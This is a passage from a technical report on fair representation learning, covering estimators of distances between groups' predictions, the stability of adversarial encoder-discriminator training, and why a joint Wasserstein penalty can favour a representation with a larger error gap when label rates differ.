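| Rank | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The average difference is 6/5, so W1 is 1.2. Pairing the lists in their original order would give 3.6. Sorting is optimal because swapping partners between two crossed pairs never increases the total distance. The group means, 4.4 and 4.0, differ by only 0.4, so W1 also reflects the wider spread in group 0.

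The gradient can be read from the table. Lowering the prediction of 9 by a small amount reduces W1 by a fifth of that amount, and so does raising the prediction of 1. When the groups have different sizes, W1 can be computed as the area between their cumulative distribution curves. Sriperumbudur and colleagues and Rychener and colleagues both give this formula.

Sorting is a good way to compute the distance if a team will only use one head. The repaired bound on the error gap contains the W1 distance between the groups' predictions among people with the same label. For yes-or-no labels, the team can compute this distance by sorting the predictions once among the positives and once among the negatives, and then penalise it directly.

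Small batches still add noise. An Adult batch of 512 contains, on average, 19 high-earning women and 108 high-earning men. With samples that small, the measured W1 would be about a third of a standard deviation even if both groups' predictions followed the same normal distribution.

### Sliced and entropic transport

Sliced Wasserstein distance extends sorting to vectors by projecting every representation onto a random direction, sorting the resulting numbers to get W1, and averaging over many directions. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) proves convergence rates that don't depend on the number of features, for samples generated over time by a random process. Independent samples are a simpler case because each projection is a one-dimensional problem with an error of about 1/√n.

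For the two identical groups with 60 features and 100 people each, the sliced estimate is about 0.18, compared with at least 9 for the plug-in W1. But the sliced distance is also smaller when the groups differ. A shift of 1 along one feature barely changes the projections onto most directions, so the average over directions is about 0.10. The noise is still larger than the signal at this batch size, and a penalty weight chosen for W1 would be about ten times too low.

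*Entropic* transport keeps the full vectors but makes the search over transport plans easier. It adds a term that favours spreading each person's mass over many partners, with a strength ε that the designer chooses. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* sets out the standard procedure, the Sinkhorn algorithm:

1. Compute the cost C of moving each person in one group to each person in the other.
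2. Replace every entry with e^(−C/ε), so that cheap moves get large entries.
3. Rescale the rows so that they add up to the first group's shares, then the columns so that they add up to the second group's, and repeat until both hold.
4. Multiply the resulting plan by the costs and add up.

That paper uses squared distances, but the procedure works equally well with the unsquared distances in W1. The best plan is unique, and the steps run quickly on graphics processors. Each repetition takes time proportional to n². The cost table has about 57,000 entries for an Adult batch of 512, but would have about 200 million for Chi and colleagues' whole training set. For this reason, the paper's barycentre method works on batches, and it ran 2 to 50 times as fast as methods that compare complete datasets.

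The smoothing adds its own bias. Suppose each group has one person at 0 and one at 1. The true W1 is 0, but with ε = 1 the plan sends 27% of the mass to the wrong point, so the computed distance is 0.27. With ε = 0.1 it is almost zero, but a smaller ε generally needs more repetitions. A common correction subtracts the average of the two groups' computed distances to themselves, which makes the result exactly zero for identical samples. Neither a smaller ε nor this correction removes the sampling error in high dimensions.

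Rychener and colleagues timed their fairness method against one that uses a Sinkhorn penalty. On a dataset about drug use, the Sinkhorn method took 416 seconds and theirs took 7. The Sinkhorn method also ran out of memory on the Adult dataset. The comparison exaggerates the time and memory that a Sinkhorn penalty needs, because the Sinkhorn method processed the whole dataset at every step.

Their own method penalises the square of a different distance, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares average similarities within and between groups. Its main advantage is that the squared MMD can be estimated without bias by leaving out each person's similarity to themselves, so even small batches give the right gradient on average. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that the error in estimating MMD shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension. However, MMD depends on a similarity function, or kernel,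 which Kim and colleagues note is hard to choose, and the guarantees for TV and W1 don't automatically apply to it.

### Histograms of single features

Alloula and colleagues estimate TV by dividing each feature's range into 50 bins, comparing the groups' shares in each bin, and averaging over all features. This is quick and needs no training, but it has three weaknesses.

Small groups look different by chance. If two groups of 60 people are drawn from the same uniform distribution over 50 bins, the estimated TV between them is about 0.5. Alloula and colleagues found values above 0.25 even between random groups in their skin-lesion data, which had 1,000 test images.

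Comparing features one at a time can also miss a difference in how they combine. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and always have the same sign in group 0 and opposite signs in group 1. Each feature has the same histogram in both groups, so the estimate is 0, but the group can be identified from the two features together, so the true TV is 1. Sliced distance would detect this difference, because the sum of the two features is always 0 in group 1 and never 0 in group 0.

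The third weakness means histograms can't be used as a penalty. A bin's count changes only when a data point crosses its edge, so there is no gradient. To reduce TV during training, Alloula and colleagues instead penalised the distance between the groups' mean representations within each label, scaled by the spread of the features. On frontal and lateral chest X-rays, this lowered their TV estimate from 0.995 to 0.87, and accuracy fell from 0.794 to 0.737. They acknowledge that this penalty can be zero while TV is high, as with any method that matches only means.

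### Comparing the methods

| Method | Estimates | Cost | Bias | Gradient | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator, cross-entropy | JS, which bounds TV | A second network | Low if the network is weak, high if it memorises | Vanishes when groups separate | Network, learning rate, group weights |
| Critic | At most slope limit × W1 | A second network | Low if the network is weak or too constrained | Persists when groups separate | Network, learning rate, slope limit |
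| Sorting | W1 for a single number | n log n | High by about 1/√n if groups match | Yes | None |
| Sliced transport | Average W1 over directions | n log n per direction | High by about 1/√n if groups match | Yes | Number of directions |
| Sinkhorn | Smoothed W1 | n² per repetition | High with many features, plus smoothing | Yes | ε, repetitions |
| Squared MMD | A different distance | n² | None with the correction | Yes | Kernel |
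| Histograms | Average TV of single features | n per feature | High in small groups, misses combinations | None | Number of bins |

Sorting is the natural first choice for a single output, because it has nothing to tune and the distance it computes bounds the error gap. For a representation that other people will reuse, a discriminator or critic can detect combinations of features that a fixed formula might miss, but this requires training a second network against the first.

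## Training as a game between encoder and discriminator

The encoder and discriminator train together with opposite objectives, which makes their training a game. Chi and colleagues call the encoder Alice and the discriminator Bob. Alice turns each person's data X into a representation Z and sends it to Bob, who also sees the person's true label Y and guesses their group A from Z and Y. Bob tries to guess as accurately as possible, while Alice looks for an encoding that makes him guess badly.

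The kind of alignment depends on the discriminator's inputs. *FairITR* (2026), a method for learning rules that assign treatments to patients, withholds the label from the discriminator, so the best encoder achieves marginal alignment. In Chi and colleagues' version, the discriminator receives the label, so the encoder only has to remove information about the group that the label doesn't reveal.

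### The equilibrium on paper

Bob's cross-entropy loss is lowest when Bob gives each group its true probability given Z and Y. If 80% of the people with a particular Z and Y belong to group 1, for example, an answer of 0.8 costs 0.50 on average, while 0.5 costs 0.69 and an overconfident 0.99 costs 0.93. The average loss of the best answers over all people is the *conditional entropy* H(A | Z, Y), the uncertainty about the group that remains once Bob has seen Z and Y. It splits into two parts:

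H(A | Z, Y) = H(A | Y) − I(A; Z | Y).

H(A | Y) is the lowest loss the discriminator can reach when it predicts the group A from the label Y alone. The *conditional mutual information* I(A; Z | Y) is how much that loss falls when the discriminator also sees the representation Z. The dataset fixes H(A | Y), so the encoder can raise the discriminator's loss only by reducing I(A; Z | Y). The minimum of I(A; Z | Y) is zero, reached exactly when Z is independent of the group among people with the same label. Chi and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 therefore places the equilibrium where this independence holds and the discriminator's predictions depend only on Y.

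At that point, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Bob is already giving the best answers, and Alice can't change his loss because he ignores Z.

Bob's loss at equilibrium is not that of a coin flip. In the Adult data, 68% of people are men, but 85% of high earners are. With Z fully aligned, Bob's best answer is an 85% chance of "man" for a high earner and 62% for anyone else, for a loss of 0.605. A team that waits for the coin-flip value of 0.693 is waiting for a Bob who performs worse than the label alone allows. (Weighting the training examples changes this ceiling, so the team should compute it with the same weights.)

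The proof assumes that Bob can use any function of Z and Y, knows the true distributions, and finds the best answers again for every encoding Alice considers. A real discriminator has a fixed size, learns from batches, and takes only a few training steps between changes to the encoder.

### The full objective

Theorem 3.3 leaves out prediction. Adding the head h and the prediction error gives the objective that Chi and colleagues train:

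min over g and h, max over f: MSE(h(Z), Y) − λ × CE(A, f(Z, Y)).

MSE is the mean squared prediction error and CE is the cross-entropy of the discriminator f. If the discriminator always gives the best answers, this equals, up to a constant,

MSE(h(Z), Y) + λ × I(A; Z | Y).

The output of the encoder that minimises this objective can still reveal the group. Suppose that keeping some feature lowers the squared error by 0.01 and raises the mutual information by 0.02. Keeping it then lowers the objective whenever λ is below 0.5. The encoder approaches complete within-label alignment as λ grows, but alignment is likely to be incomplete at a moderate λ.

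The Wasserstein version replaces the discriminator with a critic of slope at most 1:

min over g and h, max over f: MSE(h(Z), Y) + λ × [average of f(Z, Y) in group 0 − average of f(Z, Y) in group 1].

Chi and colleagues' paper prints the penalty as λ × |f(Z₀, Y) − f(Z₁, Y)|, where Z₀ and Z₁ are draws from the two groups, but omits the averages, which have to be taken before the subtraction. If Z is 0 for half of each group and 1 for the other half, the groups are identical and W1 is zero, but two people picked at random, one from each group, differ by 0.5 on average. Averaging the absolute differences would therefore penalise the encoder even when the groups are already aligned. The absolute value is unnecessary, since the critic can use −f in place of f.

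### One round of training

Chi and colleagues' Adult network has a two-layer encoder and a one-layer head, and its fifty passes through 30,162 people come to about 2,950 rounds. A round can go like this:

1. Draw a batch, with X, Y and A for each person.
2. Compute Z, and feed Z and Y to the discriminator. Update the discriminator to lower its cross-entropy, leaving the encoder alone. Repeat if the discriminator needs several updates per round.
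3. Run the updated discriminator on the batch again and compute how its loss depends on each encoder weight. Reverse the sign of this gradient and multiply it by λ.
4. Compute the gradient of the prediction error for the encoder and the head.
5. Add the encoder's two gradients together, then update the encoder and the head.

The *gradient reversal layer*, which Ganin and colleagues introduced, makes the sign change in step 3. It sits between the encoder and the discriminator, where it leaves Z unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by a negative number in the backward pass. Suppose increasing one encoder weight raises the prediction error at a rate of 0.3 and the discriminator's loss at a rate of 0.5, and λ is 0.4. The combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so training lowers the weight slightly. Without the reversal, the gradient would be 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and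 training would lower the weight much faster, making the groups easier to tell apart.

The layer also allows steps 2 to 5 to be merged, so that a single pass updates all three networks. Chi and colleagues used it this way. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), which applies the technique to a text classifier, describes this as performing the inner maximisation implicitly. But each pass moves the discriminator only one step towards its optimum, and the encoder changes at the same time.

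*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) uses a related update rule, with a second network that infers the group from the model's predictions. Besides using the reversed gradient, the rule removes any component of the prediction gradient that lies along the second network's gradient, so a step that improves predictions doesn't also help to reveal the group. The open-source toolkit Fairlearn implements this rule, and its guide *Adversarial Mitigation* warns that such methods can be difficult to train.

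### Choices and logs

The discriminator's size is largely guesswork. Ganin and colleagues used two hidden layers of 1,024 units for most of their image experiments and one layer of 100 units for handwritten digits, and they admit that these choices were arbitrary. But under their theory, the discriminator should at least be able to represent every classifier that the head can. Otherwise the head could use a difference between the groups that the penalty can't detect.

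The discriminator usually needs to learn at least as fast as the encoder. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) hides gender from a network that marks out regions of an image, using a learning rate of 0.0005 for the discriminator and 0.0001 for the encoder. It also applies *dropout* to the discriminator, switching off a random 30% of its hidden units at each step so that it is harder for the discriminator to memorise individual people.

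Implementing Ganin and colleagues' update rule as written multiplies the discriminator's gradient by λ as well as the encoder's, so with plain gradient descent and λ = 0.1 the discriminator learns a tenth as fast. In their image experiments, they avoided this by fixing the discriminator's multiplier at 1 and raising only the encoder's λ, from 0 at the start to 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point. Starting with a low λ limits the discriminator's effect on the encoder while it is still untrained and its gradients are mostly noise.

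The log should show, at regular intervals:

- the prediction error in each group, on validation data
- the discriminator's loss, next to its ceiling H(A | Y)
- the sizes of the encoder's two gradients
- the spread of Z and of the predictions.

The example loop in Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* checks the model every 50 steps while increasing the penalty weight. It stops once accuracy exceeds 80%, the parity gap is below 0.03, and the model flags between 1% and 99% of people. The last condition rules out a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer. A team that wants to reduce error gaps would check the error gap instead of the parity gap.

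### Why training may never reach the equilibrium

Reduce Z to a single number, and let x be the difference between the two groups' average Z. Let the critic be a straight line with slope y, well within its slope limit. The penalty is then

f(x, y) = xy.

The encoder adjusts x to lower this product, and the critic adjusts y to raise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the groups have the same mean and the critic is flat.

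The gradient for x is y, and the gradient for y is x. If both players take simultaneous steps of size 0.1,

new x = x − 0.1y,

new y = y + 0.1x.

Squaring both lines and adding them cancels the cross terms and leaves new x² + new y² = 1.01 × (x² + y²). Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and after 100 steps they are 1.64 away. Whenever the groups' means coincide, the critic still has a slope from earlier steps, which pushes the encoder past the point where the means match. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it, because a step of size η multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²).

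If the critic is instead updated using the encoder's new position, as in the five-step round above, x² + y² − 0.1xy stays constant. The players then circle the equilibrium forever at a distance between 0.97 and 1.03. Chi and colleagues chose simultaneous updates through gradient reversal because they considered them more stable, but in this game they are less stable than alternating updates.

Real training usually has some damping, for example from a penalty on large weights. Suppose each player also pays a cost for moving away from zero, so that the game becomes

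f(x, y) = xy + (c/2)x² − (c/2)y².

With c = 0.1 and simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the distance shrinks to 0.61 after 100 steps. With steps of size 0.3, it grows again. The distance shrinks only if the step size η is below 2c/(1 + c²), which is 0.198 here, so weaker damping requires smaller steps.

The theorem avoids the problem by assuming exact best responses. In the damped game, a critic that always finds its best slope sets y = x/c. Substituting this leaves a parabola in x with its minimum at zero, which ordinary gradient descent can find. More discriminator updates per round bring training closer to this ideal, which is a good reason to take several with a Wasserstein critic. Arjovsky and colleagues took five for each update of their image generator. Extra updates are riskier with a cross-entropy discriminator because they can make its gradient vanish.

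The choice of optimiser also matters. Adam is a variant of gradient descent that averages recent gradients (*momentum*) and rescales each step. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that simultaneous updates with Adam always diverge on games like xy, whatever the settings. In damped games where the players' interaction dominates, less momentum permits larger steps, contrary to the usual advice for training a single network. By their formula, the largest safe step is roughly proportional to (1 − β)/(1 + β), where β is the momentum setting, so lowering β from the common default of 0.9 to zero would allow steps about 19 times as large. Their analysis leaves out the randomness of batches, but lower momentum also accompanied better images in their experiments, which trained image generators on batches.

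### Three players and a limit on the learning rate

The xy game leaves out the head. *Domain Adversarial Training: A Game Perspective* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) treats the head, encoder and discriminator as three players. The head and encoder cooperate to reduce the prediction error, while the encoder and discriminator compete. A solution is a *local Nash equilibrium*, a point where no player can lower its own loss by slightly changing its own weights.

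Counting three players can change what qualifies as a solution. In one of their examples, the head has a single weight u, the encoder v and the discriminator w. The head and the encoder both minimise

½(u² + 4uv + v² − w²),

and the discriminator maximises it. At u = v = w = 0, neither the head nor the encoder can improve alone, so this is an equilibrium for three players. If they move together to u = −1 and v = 1, however, their cost falls from 0 to −1, so it isn't an equilibrium for two players. The distinction matters less in practice than it might seem. Gradient descent changes both weights at once and would drift away from such a point, and Acuna and colleagues' convergence results cover only *strict* equilibria, a condition that excludes it.

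Their main result is a limit on the learning rate. Near an equilibrium, the combined motion of the weights breaks down into components, each with an eigenvalue a + ib. The real part a is negative and measures the pull towards the equilibrium, while b measures the rotation around it. For components that rotate faster than they shrink, gradient descent with reversal is stable only if

η < −2a / (b² − a²).

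In the damped game above, a is −0.1 and b is 1, so the formula gives 0.202. This differs slightly from the exact limit of 0.198 because Acuna and colleagues approximate the steps by a continuous path.

The paper also applies the formula to a three-player game with eigenvalues of about −3 ± 99i. Its printed limit on the learning rate, 0.0062, is ten times too high, since the formula gives 0.00061. At a learning rate of 0.006, each step would increase the distance from the equilibrium by about 15%.

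### Runge-Kutta updates

Acuna and colleagues borrow *Runge-Kutta* methods from numerical analysis to permit larger steps. These methods follow a curved path more accurately. The second-order version computes the gradients for all players, takes a trial step, recomputes the gradients at the new point, and then steps from the original point using the average of the two sets of gradients.

In the xy game with steps of 0.1, this cuts the growth in distance over 100 steps from 64% to about 0.1%. Acuna and colleagues' claim that these methods remove the limit on the learning rate holds only for their continuous approximation. In their three-player example, the second-order method becomes unstable at learning rates above about 0.0067. This limit is eleven times the one for gradient descent, but the method has to compute the gradients twice.

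The method was tested on domain adaptation, with training on computer-generated images of objects and testing on photographs. It raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8% with Ganin and colleagues' original objective, but it was also run with a larger batch size, which may account for part of that gain. With a stronger recent domain adaptation method, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.4%, and training took 10,500 steps instead of 29,500. Each step took less than twice as long, so the total training time also fell.

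On handwritten digits, Adam was the least stable of the usual optimisers and diverged at learning rates above 0.001, in line with Feng and colleagues' later theory. The extra-gradient method, a well-known algorithm for games, couldn't train at rates above 0.006 and did worse than plain gradient descent.

Acuna and colleagues measured accuracy on a new domain but didn't measure error gaps between demographic groups. Their theory also assumes that training starts near an equilibrium, which they concede is hard to check. The 2026 papers on text classification and image segmentation still use ordinary gradient reversal.

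### Smoothing the group labels

*Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) changes the discriminator's targets instead of the optimiser. For a member of group 0, the target probability of belonging to group 0 is, say, 90% rather than 100%, which discourages extreme confidence. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, this raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 61.7% to 65.9%. Of these results, this is the most closely related to subgroup errors, though it doesn't show how the gap between groups changed.

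In a simplified model of training near an equilibrium, simultaneous updates to the encoder and discriminator are not guaranteed to converge. Alternating updates converge if the learning rate is small enough, and using 90% targets raises the maximum rate by a quarter.

They also argue that smoothing restores the gradient when the groups don't overlap, but it doesn't if the discriminator is optimal. An optimal discriminator then assigns 90% probability to each person's true group, however far apart the groups are, so the encoder still gets no gradient.

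Training the discriminator on smoothed labels, but computing the encoder's gradient from the true labels, would help by making that gradient larger. For groups at 0 and 1 and the S-shaped discriminator from the previous section, the gradient is then 0.44, compared with 0.0009 for that section's nearly certain discriminator.

### Symptoms of failure

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to try |
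|---|---|---|
| Losses swing up and down without settling | Steps too large for the amount of damping | Lower learning rates, less momentum, alternating or Runge-Kutta updates |
| Discriminator's loss falls to almost zero early and stays there | Discriminator has overwhelmed the encoder | Fewer discriminator updates, a margin loss, swapped labels, a Wasserstein critic |
| Discriminator's loss sits at H(A \| Y) from the start | Discriminator too small or too slow | A larger network, more updates per round, a higher learning rate |
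| Z or the predictions barely vary between people | Penalty too strong, or too strong too soon | A lower λ or a slower increase, restarting from an earlier checkpoint |

The losses can swing because of the game between encoder and discriminator or because small batches add noise. A team can tell the difference by halving the learning rates. If the swings become slower and smaller, the game is the likely cause. Averaging the discriminator's loss over many batches also helps, since the noise mostly averages out while a slow cycle remains visible.

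In *Towards Stable and Comprehensive Domain Alignment*, Yang, Zou and colleagues (2020) observed that discriminators reached very high accuracy early in training, after which the encoder could hardly improve. To fix this, they use a *margin loss*, which stops rewarding the discriminator once its scores for the two groups are a set distance apart.

Ganin and colleagues point to another remedy, from image generation, that replaces the reversed gradient with the gradient of a different loss, usually the discriminator's loss with the group labels swapped. Swapping the labels raises the encoder's gradient from 0.0009 to about 20 for the nearly certain discriminator just mentioned, so λ may need to be reduced.

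A discriminator loss stuck at chance level is the most deceptive symptom, because successful alignment produces the same loss. Suppose half of each group is ill, and Z is +1 for ill patients in group 0 and healthy patients in group 1, and −1 for everyone else. Z and the label Y together identify the group exactly. But a discriminator without a hidden layer can only use a weighted sum of Z and Y, so its loss stays at the chance level of 0.693 and the penalty has no effect. To distinguish this failure from real alignment, a team can train a larger network as a probe on the finished representation.

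Collapsed features can also look like success if the log contains only the discriminator's loss and the parity gap. On Adult, a classifier that labels everyone a low earner is 75% accurate and has no parity gap, but its error gap is 20 points. With squared error, a collapsed model can have no error gap either, as when it always predicts ½. Checking the spread of the predictions reveals the collapse in both cases, because the spread is zero.

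## When the groups have different label rates

Within-label alignment is easy to set up for a yes-or-no label, because the training code can compare the groups once among positives and once among negatives. With a label such as medical spending, few patients in a batch of 512 will have exactly the same value as anyone else, so the code can't compare the groups at each value. Chi and colleagues therefore use *joint alignment*, which treats each person's representation and label as one point (Z, Y) and penalises the distance between the two groups' distributions of these points. People with slightly different spending then count as close, so the comparison doesn't require a separate sample of patients at each value.

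The encoder can't change Y, so if the groups' label distributions differ, their joint distributions differ too, and the distance between them can't reach zero. In the discriminator version, the encoders that reach the optimum are still the ones that give Z the same distribution in both groups at each label (Theorem 3.3). An encoder that minimises W1 between the joint distributions need not do this when the label distributions differ, contrary to Chi and colleagues' Theorem 3.4.

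### Two encoders

Suppose two groups of patients are the same size, half of group 0 and three-quarters of group 1 are ill, and the inputs are enough to identify every ill patient. The *exact encoder* outputs Z = 1 for ill patients and Z = 0 for healthy ones. The *lossy encoder* does the same, except that it outputs Z = 0 for a third of the ill patients in group 1.

| Patients | Group 0, either encoder | Group 1, exact | Group 1, lossy |
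|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, Z = 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Ill, Z = 0 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Ill, Z = 1 | 50% | 75% | 50% |

If the head predicts Z, the exact encoder leads to no errors. The lossy encoder leads to no errors in group 0 and a 25% error rate in group 1, a gap of 25 percentage points.

To turn group 0's joint distribution into group 1's, a transport plan has to move 25% of the mass from healthy to ill. Distance is again the sum of the coordinate differences. With the exact encoder, Z changes along with Y, so this mass moves a distance of 2 and the joint W1 is 0.50. With the lossy encoder, the mass can move from healthy patients with Z = 0 to ill patients with Z = 0, a distance of 1, so the joint W1 is 0.25.

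| Measure | Exact encoder | Lossy encoder | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint W1 (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.25 | lossy |
| Joint TV (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.25 | tie |
| Discriminator's best cross-entropy (higher is better) | 0.659 | 0.585 | exact |

The W1 penalty is half as large for the lossy encoder, which creates the gap, as for the other encoder, and an exact TV penalty is the same for both. The cross-entropy game correctly penalizes the lossy encoder more. With that encoder, only group 1 has ill patients with Z = 0, so a discriminator can identify those patients as members of group 1 with certainty.

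The prediction error outweighs the W1 penalty only when the penalty's weight is low enough. The best head for the lossy encoder predicts 0.25 at Z = 0, which gives an overall squared error of 0.094. The lossy encoder therefore has the lower total objective once the weight on the true W1 exceeds 0.375.

An encoder that can rescale its features can lower the penalty more easily. If it outputs 0.01 instead of 1 for every ill patient, the joint W1 falls to 0.2525 and the head can still predict perfectly. This is the scale problem again. Normalising Z fixes it, but doing so removes the harmless way to lower the penalty and leaves the harmful one.

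### Where the proof fails

The proof of Theorem 3.4 starts correctly. Any plan that turns one joint distribution into the other also moves the labels, so the joint W1 is at least W1(labels). The next step is the claim that within-label alignment reaches this minimum, because matching equal distributions of Z requires no movement. This holds only where the plan pairs people who have the same label. When label rates differ, every plan has to pair some healthy patients with ill ones, and a useful Z differs between them. In the example, W1(labels) is 0.25. The lossy encoder's joint W1 equals this minimum, but the exact encoder's is larger despite perfect within-label alignment.

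Because the cost of a plan is the movement in Z plus the movement in Y,

joint W1 ≥ W1(Z) + W1(labels),

where W1(Z) compares the groups' whole distributions of Z, ignoring labels. An encoder can reach the minimum only if W1(Z) is zero, which is marginal alignment. The lossy encoder does have marginal alignment, since it gives Z = 1 to half of each group. So a strong enough joint W1 penalty pushes the encoder towards demographic parity, with the costs in accuracy that this brings when label rates differ. For a yes-or-no label with unequal rates, only a useless representation can have both marginal and within-label alignment. No useful encoder that minimises the joint W1 can therefore behave as the theorem says.

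The theorem does hold when the groups have the same label distribution. The minimum is then zero, since even an encoder that gives everyone the same Z reaches it. W1 is zero only for identical distributions, and if the joint distributions are identical, so are the distributions of Z at each label. The counterexample and this corrected condition were worked out for this report and do not come from a published source.

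A small joint W1 still limits the error gap, because the gap in average absolute error is at most the joint W1 when the head's slope is at most 1. This follows from the argument Zhao used for smooth predictors. The bound is 0.25 for the lossy encoder and 0.50 for the exact one, but the actual gaps are 0.25 and 0. Minimising the joint W1 therefore favours the lossy encoder here, even though its error gap is larger.

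Even with equal label distributions, the joint W1 can be small but not zero while the groups remain far apart within each label. Chemseddine, Hagemann and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching* that the joint W1 is at most the average within-label W1, and show that it can be strictly smaller. Suppose the label is medical spending, and half of each group spends £1,000 and half spends £1,100. In group 0, Z is 0 for the lower spenders and 1 for the higher spenders, and in group 1 these values are reversed. The within-label W1 is 1. But if spending is measured in thousands of pounds, a transport plan can keep everyone's Z fixed and move their label by 0.1, so the joint W1 is only 0.1.

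Chemseddine and colleagues address this by allowing only transport plans that keep each person's label fixed. The minimum average distance moved under such a plan equals the average within-label W1. In the critic's version, the slope limit applies to changes in Z but not in Y. This method also requires the groups to have equal label distributions. Otherwise, no plan can keep every label fixed, and the critic can increase its output without limit by adding ever larger numbers to the scores of everyone with a particular label.

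### Reweighting the groups

The most direct remedy is to weight people so that both groups have the same label distribution when the code computes the distance. In the example the overall label rate is 62.5%. To give both groups that rate, each person's weight is the overall share of their label divided by its share in their own group:

| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Group 1 | 1.50 | 0.83 |

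After reweighting, the joint W1 is 0 for the exact encoder and 0.21 for the lossy one, so the penalty now correctly favours the exact encoder. Reweighting also makes the discriminator's log easier to interpret. The label no longer carries any information about the group, so with equally weighted groups the discriminator's loss at full alignment is 0.693, the loss from giving each group a probability of 0.5.

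Reweighting adds noise, because it makes the penalty depend more on rare cases. On Adult, raising women's label rate from 11.4% to the overall 24.8% gives each high-earning woman a weight of 2.2. The roughly 19 such women in a batch of 512 then account for a quarter of the group's weight. The usual formula gives the batch's 166 women an effective sample size of about 141. The weights also affect only the penalty. Label rates still differ in the population where the model is used, so the part of the error gap that comes from this difference can remain.

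When the label is a quantity, a team can estimate the weights by training a small classifier to predict the group from the label alone. This method fails for label values that occur in only one group, and the penalty has to leave out people with those values.

*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, DCFR, that handles such labels automatically with a different weighting. Its discriminator objective weights each person by the other group's share of the people who have the same value of a feature that may legitimately affect the decision, such as income. If everyone with a given value belongs to one group, they all get a weight of zero. The method works the same way with true labels in place of the feature.

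Ghassemi and colleagues object that the DCFR penalty can be small while the groups differ greatly. This happens because each level's term is its TV multiplied by both groups' shares of that level. If one group makes up 1% of a level, the term is only about 0.01 even when the groups are completely separated. Dividing each term by the product of the two shares would fix this, but would make the estimates for rare groups noisier.

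*FairBatch* (2020) also changes the mix of groups within each label, but it does so in the prediction loss and doesn't use a distance. It adjusts each group's sampling rate during training to shrink the difference in loss between groups among examples with the same label.

### A discriminator for each label

With a yes-or-no label, a team can avoid the joint distribution altogether. Zhao and colleagues train one discriminator, d₀, only on people with negative labels and another, d₁, only on people with positive labels. Their objective is

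min over g and h, max over d₀ and d₁: BER(h(Z), Y) − λ × [BER₀(d₀(Z), A) + BER₁(d₁(Z), A)].

BER is the balanced error rate, the sum of the discriminator's false positive and false negative rates, and each subscript restricts it to people with that label. The lowest balanced error a discriminator can reach is 1 minus the TV between the groups in its input. With ideal discriminators, the penalty is therefore λ times the sum of the two within-label TVs, up to a constant, and label rates don't appear in it. The sum of the TVs is 0 for the exact encoder and 1/3 for the lossy one.

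In practice, Zhao and colleagues replace the error rates with weighted cross-entropy. A training round works as it does with one discriminator, except that the code sends each person's representation to the discriminator for their true label. The weights make both groups count equally in each discriminator's loss and both labels count equally in the prediction loss.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if a classifier satisfies equalised odds, the two groups' error rates add up to at most twice the balanced error (FNR plus FPR). This bound is loose. If FNR and FPR are both 0.18, the error rates add up to 0.36, but the bound allows 0.72.

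In the trials described earlier, one version kept the two discriminators but used an ordinary prediction loss. On Adult, it had a small equalised-odds gap but didn't narrow the error gap. That gap closed only with the balanced loss and a penalty weight of 1,000. On COMPAS, the ordinary-loss version was slightly worse than the full method on both fairness and summed error.

The two-discriminator version also reduced the equalised-odds gap on Adult more than Madras and colleagues' method, which uses one discriminator for both labels. Zhao and colleagues credit both the separate networks and the cross-entropy loss, but we can't tell from the comparison which one mattered because the methods differ in both.

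Splitting the data leaves each discriminator with fewer examples to learn from. In a batch from the Adult dataset, the few high-earning women carry as much total weight as all the high-earning men, and the discriminator could easily memorise those women if the same ones appeared often enough.

### Binning a continuous label

When the label is a quantity, a team can still make within-label comparisons by dividing the label into ranges, such as deciles, and treating each range as one label. The width of the ranges involves a trade-off.

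In a wide bin, the groups' labels can still differ. Suppose a bin covers spending from £1,000 to £2,000, with its group 0 members mostly near the bottom and its group 1 members mostly near the top. A perfect model's predictions would then differ between the groups by up to £1,000, and the penalty would push the encoder to remove this real difference.

Narrow bins contain too few people to estimate a distance. Ghassemi and colleagues used deciles of law school admission test scores with batches of 128, which leaves about 13 people per bin, or roughly six of each sex. With samples that small, the measured W1 between two identical bell curves is about 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers made sure each batch contained at least one person from every level, but one person is far too few.

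An alternative suggested by Chemseddine and colleagues' work keeps the label continuous. Multiplying the label by a large number before computing the joint W1 increases the distance between people with different labels, which discourages matching them. In the spending example, a factor of ten raises the joint W1 from 0.1 to 1, the true within-label distance. A very large factor has the same drawback as narrow bins, because each person can then be matched only with the few people whose labels are closest. Rescaling also can't replace reweighting. In the two-encoder example, it adds the same amount to both encoders' joint W1, so the lossy encoder still has a joint W1 that is 0.25 lower.

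### Bi-causal transport

Ghassemi and colleagues propose FairBiT, a method whose penalty is based on *bi-causal* transport, which restricts how a plan may pair people. FairBiT applies this kind of transport to a model's predictions and the levels of a legitimate feature. If true labels replace those levels, the label of a person's partner may depend on the person's own label but not on the person's prediction, and the same must hold with the two people's roles swapped.

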